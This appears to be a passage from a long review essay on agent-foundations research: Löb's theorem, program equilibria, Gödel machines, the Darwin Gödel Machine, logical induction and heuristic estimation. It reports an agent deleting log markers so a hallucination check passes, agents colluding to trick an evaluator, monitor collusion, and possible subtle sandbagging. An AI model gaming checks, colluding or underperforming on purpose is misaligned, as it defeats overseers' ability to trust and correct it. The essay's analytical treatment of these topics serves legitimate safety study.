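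*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that this program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider simulation more practical than proof, but note that a generalized version of the 2019 program does not work in every game with three or more players.

MIRI's researchers came to a similar idea when they replaced proofs with probabilistic predictions. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that this change partly overcame the obstacle that Löb's theorem had posed to programs trusting themselves. But it also removed the cooperation that the theorem made possible between programs that act on proofs. A substitute called NicerBot cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. Programs that can read each other's code can therefore cooperate without Löb's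 theorem.

### Language models that read and write programs

Open-source games were almost entirely theoretical until language models could write programs. People had written programs for a few earlier tournaments, but many contestants relied on crude tricks such as checking the opponent's code for a particular word. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an early tournament apparently included the words other programs searched for and defected anyway.

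Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such code. They took 239 programs for the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly, and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the names of the strategies, and still 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

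They then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each agent wrote a new program ten times, after seeing its opponent's previous program and the results. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, using both the iterated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid.

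The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, populations of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the coin game plain score-maximizers took over and cooperation did not last.

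None of this work used Löb's theorem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recommend open-source games partly because people can formally verify code, but their experiments did not use formal verification. Repeated play also allows tit for tat without reading code, so these experiments provide little evidence about the one-shot dilemma that FairBot was meant to solve. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix, but this does not show that a working system relies on the result.

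### Neural network weights as source code

In principle, a neural network's weights can serve as readable source code, since the weights and the software that runs them determine what the network does. But agents that cooperate by proof must also prove things about each other's behavior, and according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al., 2025), for a large network "it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about its output".

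FairBot's argument depends on line 1 of the proof, which is that each program will cooperate if a proof of the other's cooperation exists. Running a network on a single input proves its output for that input, but nobody has shown how to prove a conditional statement like line 1 about a large language model, whose response to a proof depends on billions of weights. A developer could avoid the problem by letting a small conventional program make the final decision, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. The theorem would then apply to the small program, but each side would still need to know that the network behind it could not override the decision.

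The crude test for identical code may suit neural networks better. Developers run many copies of the same model, and comparing two files of weights is easy. But a language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the documents it has read, so matching weights would not guarantee that both copies cooperate. If the test also covered instructions and documents, two copies working for different companies would fail it.

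In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld wonders which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. He and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents with good but uncertain beliefs about each other. Duclaux and colleagues tried to model such beliefs directly. They gave eight small programs varying amounts of information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (exactly which opponent they faced). In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. At an information level of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

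The sharp jump depends on the programs and cooperation rule the researchers chose. A more general theorem in the same paper applies when both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. In that case, reading code adds nothing, and mutual defection is the only remaining outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that can recognize tests might create this problem by cooperating when tested and defecting in real use.

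Cooperation between AI models may itself be dangerous, because a model that developers use to monitor another could hide the other's misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should control what such models can learn about each other. The concept could transfer to real systems, although the team acknowledges the gap between its toy programs and large neural networks.

As motivation, they cite reports of 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. These incidents are weak evidence for the theory because the agents may all have wanted the same outcome. In that case, they were not in a prisoner's dilemma and had a reason to help each other without proving anything.

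In August 2026, the person whom the 2014 paper credits with its main result commented online on an essay by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had praised this kind of work. The commenter did not think agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AI systems now being developed, and called it "only" an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy". The commenter left it to someone else to say whether the field deserved money or prestige.

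## Self-improving programs that must prove each change is good

Löb's theorem allows two FairBots to cooperate, but it causes trouble for a program that must approve its own replacement. The best-known design for such a program is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presented it as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

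### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher itself), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the machine's lifetime. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms makes the total reward rise by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input equals 11.

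The searcher proposes new code and looks for a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the old code. When it finds one, the machine switches immediately. Keeping the old code means continuing to search, which might find something better later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the machine's resources.

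Unlike AIXI, the Gödel machine could in principle run on a real computer, and its utility function can penalize the time it spends searching, but the proofs it needs are hard to find. To prove that a new planning routine will help a robot, the machine needs strong enough axioms about the robot's surroundings, and nobody knows how to write those for a kitchen or a road. Schmidhuber accepted that even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose benefit it couldn't prove. He didn't consider this a serious loss, arguing that without such a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people routinely improve software without proofs, by trying a change and keeping it if it works.

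### Why an agent that relies on proof can't trust its copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a more specific problem with *tiling* agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the same goals repeat from one successor to the next like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) and reported that the most straightforward way to formalize such agents runs into what they called the *Löbian obstacle*.

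Suppose an agent has a goal *G* and a set of axioms *T*, and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action leads to *G*. It is considering whether to build a faster successor with the same rule and axioms.

1. The agent can't simulate everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on the rule the successor follows.
2. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*.
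3. The agent needs to conclude that *b* really does lead to *G*. For that, it needs the principle "if *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*, then *b* leads to *G*".
4. The agent can use only what *T* proves. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this principle only for those actions that *T* already proves will lead to *G*.

The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible actions separately, which is what it was trying to avoid. The same argument applies to an exact copy of the agent, and even to the agent itself at a later time.

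Some rewrites avoid the problem. If a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one but runs faster, the agent can prove that directly. The obstacle matters when the new code will make decisions that the old code cannot predict. A new proof searcher for a Gödel machine is an example, since its value depends on rewrites it hasn't found yet.

### Partial solutions

The simplest remedy is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses plain *T*, but that successor can approve only agents with still weaker axioms. An agent that starts with 100 layers of these axioms can have about 100 generations of successors, each a weaker reasoner than the last, although self-improvement is meant to produce better reasoners.

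Another remedy starts the countdown at a number κ that the agents never specify. Each agent must prove that its plan works whatever κ is, and it may rely on a successor's theorems after replacing κ with κ − 1. Suppose the goal is to avoid an accident for κ more steps. If the successor has proved this for its own actions, the agent may count on κ − 1 safe steps after the handover. Adding its own safe step before the handover gives κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor, and both can use the same axioms. This gets around Löb's theorem, but there is no independent reason to discount a theorem because a successor proved it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed".

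Loosening the rules too far causes a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed in 2014. An agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button eventually. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

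LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists later attempts that replace proof with probability. An agent might, for instance, be nearly certain that its reasoning is sound without having to prove it. Some attempts use logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In their experimental work *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself but dropped the proofs, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Even an obvious improvement, such as an extra testing tool, can confuse an agent whose model isn't used to it.

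The system began with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and gave the more promising agents up to 200.

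On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose among them.

The self-editing made a difference, since progress soon slowed in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the changes. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

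The test scores still somewhat overstated the improvement. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores probably explains part of the difference between the best agent's two results.

The system required neither a proof nor a better score before adding a new agent to its archive. The agent only had to run and still be able to edit code. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. So the system worked partly because it did not require every change to be good. A Gödel machine could in theory accept a temporary setback too, but only after proving that it would help in the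 long run.

The language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the method to reduce a fault in which a model reports running a tool when it hasn't, and may invent the results. They scored agents with a check that relied on markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers, although the researchers had told it not to, and its score rose because the check could no longer detect the fault. The archive recorded every code change, which made the trick easy to trace.

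This is ordinary reward hacking, except that the agent was editing code that its descendants would inherit. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, self-improvement could amplify the problem over successive generations.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems leave less of the process under human control and are in one respect closer to Schmidhuber's design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the machine's designers intended this to approximate the Gödel machine, in which a rewrite's value also depends on the later rewrites it makes possible. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

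Hyperagents, a 2026 system from some of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with improvements in several fields. None of these systems has to prove that a change is beneficial.

These systems take their names from the Gödel machine, but it is harder to judge how much else they took from it. Researchers had been discussing self-improving machines since at least the 1960s, and Zhang and colleagues report that another team built a coding agent that edits its own code at about the same time. Once language models could write good software, somebody would surely have used one to edit its own source code anyway. The engineers removed the proof requirement, which was Schmidhuber's specific contribution.

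### How developers approve new models

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

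The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to stop it from increasing over the next year.

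If the overall pace of progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, researchers would need to work about four to nine times as fast. This model is rough, but other figures are consistent with it. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

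Nobody proves that the resulting models are safe. Anthropic tests each one and uses the results to argue its case in a risk report, and outsiders have found weaknesses in those arguments. In May 2026, METR concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

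### What a proof would add

Critics of the tiling work saw the obstacle as a product of the formalism. Löb's theorem blocks an agent only if the agent requires proof. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs despite Turing's result on halting, and the critics expected Löb's theorem to be equally harmless in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports their view, since it approved a long line of successors without running into anything like the obstacle.

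Defenders of the work had in mind systems that would rewrite themselves far more often. If a system makes a billion changes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about 1,000 will corrupt them. No benchmark could show that the chance per change is low enough, so the defenders saw formal proof as the only way to be sufficiently confident. Their argument is weaker if someone can detect and undo bad changes, as the archive allowed, but that requires tests that reveal those changes.

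Tests work well when the testers can recognize a good answer. The coding benchmark SWE-bench is easy to score because people had already fixed the problems in it. Testers have no such solutions to compare against when a model designs experiments they can't follow. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in real use. Anthropic found no explicit case of Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately underperforming, but warned that sufficiently subtle underperformance could easily escape its assessment.

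A proof requirement would not have prevented the trick with the markers, however. Removing them raised the score, so a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function would have been right to make the change, and might have proved that it was an improvement. A proof can show that a new version keeps the old version's goal, but not that the goal was the right one. For a language model, nobody can yet even state the theorem to be proved, because no one knows how to express "pursues what its developers intended" as a property of billions of weights.

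The critics therefore seem right about the obstacle, which has not affected any working system. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into it while asking how to trust a successor whose actions nobody can predict, and developers now face that question with every new model. The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem without formal logic in the 1960s, when he predicted that machines would design better machines. He added that this would be good for people only if the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

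Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part it cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle because this part would never have to approve its own replacement. Engineers might be able to verify the part if it were small enough, but it would still need a way to recognize which successors should be halted.

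## Logical inductors and reflective oracles

Gödel machines and FairBots cannot use a mathematical claim until they have proved it, but mathematicians can be fairly sure of a conjecture long before anyone proves it. Researchers at MIRI wanted a formal model of a reasoner with sensible beliefs about claims it has not had time to prove or disprove. They also wanted a model of an agent that can reason about other agents as powerful as itself.

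### Probabilities for a digit of pi

Nobody has calculated the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. Since the digits show no known pattern, someone who had to bet on it would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. But this answer violates a law of ordinary probability theory: if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the definition of pi alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner must give a probability of 0 that it is.

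To meet this standard, a reasoner must already have worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem by 1950. Solomonoff's predictor avoids it by assuming unlimited computation, so the output of any given program is treated as known and the only uncertainty is about which program produced the data.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the standard with a weaker one based on a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes its results, for example by releasing every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters by day *n*.

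Each trader is a program that, on day *n*, can run for a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>, before placing its orders. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover outputs that theorem, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

The value of a trader's shares may depend on questions that are still open, so its holdings can have a different value under each outcome that the prover has not yet ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

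Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which sentence is true.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the logical induction criterion. Each day, the algorithm combines more traders from a list into a single firm. It scales down each trader's bets to keep losses within a budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

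The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, however the open questions turn out. Over all days the gains add up to less than $1, so the firm cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader.

The prices and the trades depend on each other. To ensure that this circular dependence has a solution, the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high price must then have some price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once.

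The theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. For 100 sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10<sup>200</sup> lists. Checking one list can require calculating the firm's profit for up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it. It depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

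### What the prices learn

A trader with polynomial time can calculate the *n*th digit of pi by day *n*, so the paper uses positions that grow too fast for any trader to reach. If the traders can find no pattern in those digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each new digit, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and earn an average of 5 cents a share indefinitely.

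Prices can also become accurate long before the prover finds a proof. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no general proof of this exists. The prover can confirm each case only by running the program, which might take a million years. The reasoner still learns the pattern, and for large *n* it is almost certain of the *n*th case by day *n*.

Logical inductors also handle self-reference well. Consider the sentence "on day *n*, this sentence will cost less than 80 cents". If its price that day is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. After the inductor has priced enough such sentences, the price lands so close to 80 cents that no trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

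Logical inductors also have a self-trust property, which bears on the problem Löb's theorem poses for agents that must trust their successors. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, it gives the claim a probability of at least about 95% now. Agents that rely on proof cannot trust their own future proofs in this general way. But the self-trust property covers only beliefs, so it does not guarantee that a successor will keep the same goals.

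All these results describe the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that run must be. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its prices for the first trillion days could be random. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day someone might want to use them.

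### How people received it

The paper helped MIRI get more funding from its largest institutional funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research. In October 2017 the foundation recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). Its 2016 grant had been smaller, partly because it had difficulty judging the technical quality of MIRI's work.

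Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to a few developments, starting with a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the foundation as saying that it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

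One reviewer's enthusiasm is good evidence that the mathematics was sound and interesting, but weak evidence that machine learning researchers wanted to use it. The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, which suited it better than a machine learning conference would have.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a practical test in a narrow domain, with the market restricted to very simple traders and approximate prices found by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They wanted to know whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. No prominent AI system seems to have come from this suggestion.

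Machine learning already had a practical answer to a narrower version of the problem. In Go, the winner under perfect play from a given position is a mathematical fact, but it usually takes too long to compute. In early 2016, months before the paper, DeepMind's AlphaGo used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from such positions. The network learned from millions of examples, without relying on a theory of logical uncertainty.

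Parts of the mathematics also had precedents. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had used continuity to choose forecasts that a given betting strategy could not beat, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2012 learning algorithm built on prediction markets in their paper. Garrabrant and colleagues added a single criterion that covers every sentence of a formal language and implies a dozen desirable properties. Experiments would probably not have produced this criterion, but nobody building AI systems appears to have needed it.

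### Estimates that come with reasons

The work closest to a practical successor comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Christiano was studying probabilities for unproved sentences before 2016, and *Logical Induction* cites that research and acknowledges his comments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu returned to the subject with a different approach.

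The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Calculating the chance that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is extremely hard. But without any known connection between the two events, the natural estimate is the product of their probabilities, 1/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup>, which gives about *N*/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup> pairs up to *N*.

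For numbers up to a million, this predicts about 5,200 pairs. Accounting for known connections, such as *x* + 2 being odd whenever *x* is, raises the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because small numbers are prime more often than numbers near a million.

An overlooked reason can also invalidate such an estimate. The same multiplication predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

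Christiano and colleagues wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Further arguments may change the guess, but irrelevant or repeated ones should not. They listed six properties a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had them all. They credited the multiplication rule, which they called the presumption of independence, to an earlier account by the mathematician Terence Tao.

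Such an estimator would reach its 10% for a digit of pi through a heuristic argument that nothing in the calculation favours one digit over another. A logical inductor's market arrives at 10 cents because traders profit from how often 7s have come up before. This difference matters for safety because a model could behave well in every past test and still contain a mechanism that makes it misbehave in some rare situation. An analysis of the model's weights might reveal that mechanism even though its test record would not.

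*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as a logical inductor eventually expects no change, on average, in its own beliefs. But the paper names Tao's work as perhaps the closest precedent outside its own line of research.

### Rare outputs of language models

Even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen regularly to a model that answers billions of requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why testing can't measure such risks. If a failure is much rarer than one in *n*, *n* random tests will almost always find no failures, whether the true probability is 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>. The researchers studied the chance that a small language model's top choice for the next word or word fragment is one particular unlikely item,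 as a simple stand-in for the chance of a catastrophe.

They tried two types of estimate. One fits a simple distribution to numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and extends it to extreme values. The other, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Both beat plain sampling, as the ARC researcher Jacob Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*, but importance sampling did best. It is also closer to what testers already do when they look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

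*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes another idea from statistics, breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplying their probabilities. If an output requires six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred, its probability is one in a million. Estimating each step takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole event directly. Physicists used a similar method in the 1950s to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield.

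### Beating random sampling

*Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted that year, which is to estimate a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's researchers conjecture that an algorithm using the network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The algorithm would work from an explanation of the network that, according to *Competing with sampling*, could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

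Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The researchers gave theirs random weights and estimated the average output over random inputs.

Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without ever running the network on an input. The simplest versions track only the units' averages and variation. More accurate ones also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm treats any relationships it does not track as absent, in the spirit of the presumption of independence.

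Sampling takes time proportional to the square of the network's width to reach a given small error, while the new method takes time proportional to the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with a more common type of unit, four hidden layers and a width of 256, their method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events became rarer. They also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another.

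This result is about neural networks with random weights, and has not yet been extended to useful, trained networks. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the relationships that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that produce a dangerous output. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to find such explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet".

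If the bet succeeds, developers could estimate risks too small for any test to detect, which defenders of the tiling work thought only proof could do. Logical induction would deserve little of the credit, because ARC inherited its question of how to make good guesses about computations nobody has carried out, but does not use its market, traders or prices.

The method is meant to save computing time, so it did not come from unbounded analysis either. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the basic algorithm was already in an appendix to the 2022 paper. The researchers found the details that made it accurate only after they set out to beat sampling. Having a practical method to measure their results against seems to have helped them more than another list of desirable properties would have.

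### Agents as powerful as each other

A logical inductor has too little time to settle every question, but nothing in its mathematical world reasons about it. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, considers an agent inside a world larger than itself. The essay groups the difficulties under four headings: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model its world, how it can trust successors, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The world is much harder to model when it contains other agents, because their models may include the first agent.

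Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each believes that the other always plays heads or always plays tails, so the best plan is to watch the opponent's first move and respond to it. Both players follow this plan, but neither considers that the other might. If they add the plan to the strategies they consider possible, the best response changes, and they have to add that response too.

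In game theory, the *grain of truth* problem is to ensure that each player's beliefs give some probability, however small, to what the other will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who satisfy this condition in a repeated game will end up close to a Nash equilibrium. But it is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. AIXI fails the condition when it faces another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable.

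A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that gets around this. A program that tosses coins can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also query it, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. For programs that always finish, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

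That last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. The logical inductor avoids its paradox in much the same way, with a price of almost exactly 80 cents.

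In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein considered all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. A program with the oracle can also compute an ideal Bayesian agent that gives weight to all of these environments. Each such agent therefore gives some weight to environments that contain the others.

A Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may still explore too little and play badly, as AIXI can with a bad prior. The researchers therefore used *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. These agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

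The paper calls its solution "purely theoretical". Its main practical suggestion is that programs can approximate a reflective oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that the theorem does not ensure cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on the agents' priors and on chance.

Game-playing programs had dealt with equally strong opponents more simply, by playing against copies of themselves. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published a self-play method that provably approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player games such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Later poker programs used versions of it to beat professionals. The method works without explaining how two ideal reasoners could hold consistent beliefs about each other.

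### The revival of 2025

Several papers returned to these questions in 2025. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, which critics had mostly asserted without proof. They focused on a variant that uses the Solomonoff prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. This is risky because Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes a computable source, and an agent that plans perfectly over all computable worlds is not computable.

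*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth and co-authors, constructs strategies with a grain of truth for any computable game. Some of them approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players start without knowing the game. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the right answer by revising its guesses, although nobody can tell when the guesses have stopped changing. The result is more general than the one from 2016, but the strategies are no easier to run.

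*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, makes self-prediction the basis of cooperation. Its agents are uncertain about themselves as well as the rest of the world, so they also predict their own actions. If an agent knows that another runs a similar algorithm, its own likely choice is evidence about the other's. Two such agents can therefore cooperate where agents that treat themselves as separate from the world would not. Douglas Hofstadter argued informally in 1983 that rational players who know they think alike should cooperate for this reason.

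Meulemans and colleagues prove that their ideal agents can form consistent predictions of each other, and suggest that these agents could become a standard for multi-agent learning. The paper's abstract describes no training method or experiment, so the revival has so far produced mainly better theorems about ideal agents.

The idea of self-prediction suggests an experiment. Researchers could have language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, sometimes against copies of themselves and sometimes against different models, and separately measure how well each model predicts its own choices. Cooperation alone would be weak evidence for the theory, because models may have learned from human writing that cooperating is good. But if models cooperated more with copies, and those that predicted themselves best showed the largest difference, that would support the theory, because the experiment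 could have contradicted it.

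## Formal models of shutdown and power-seeking

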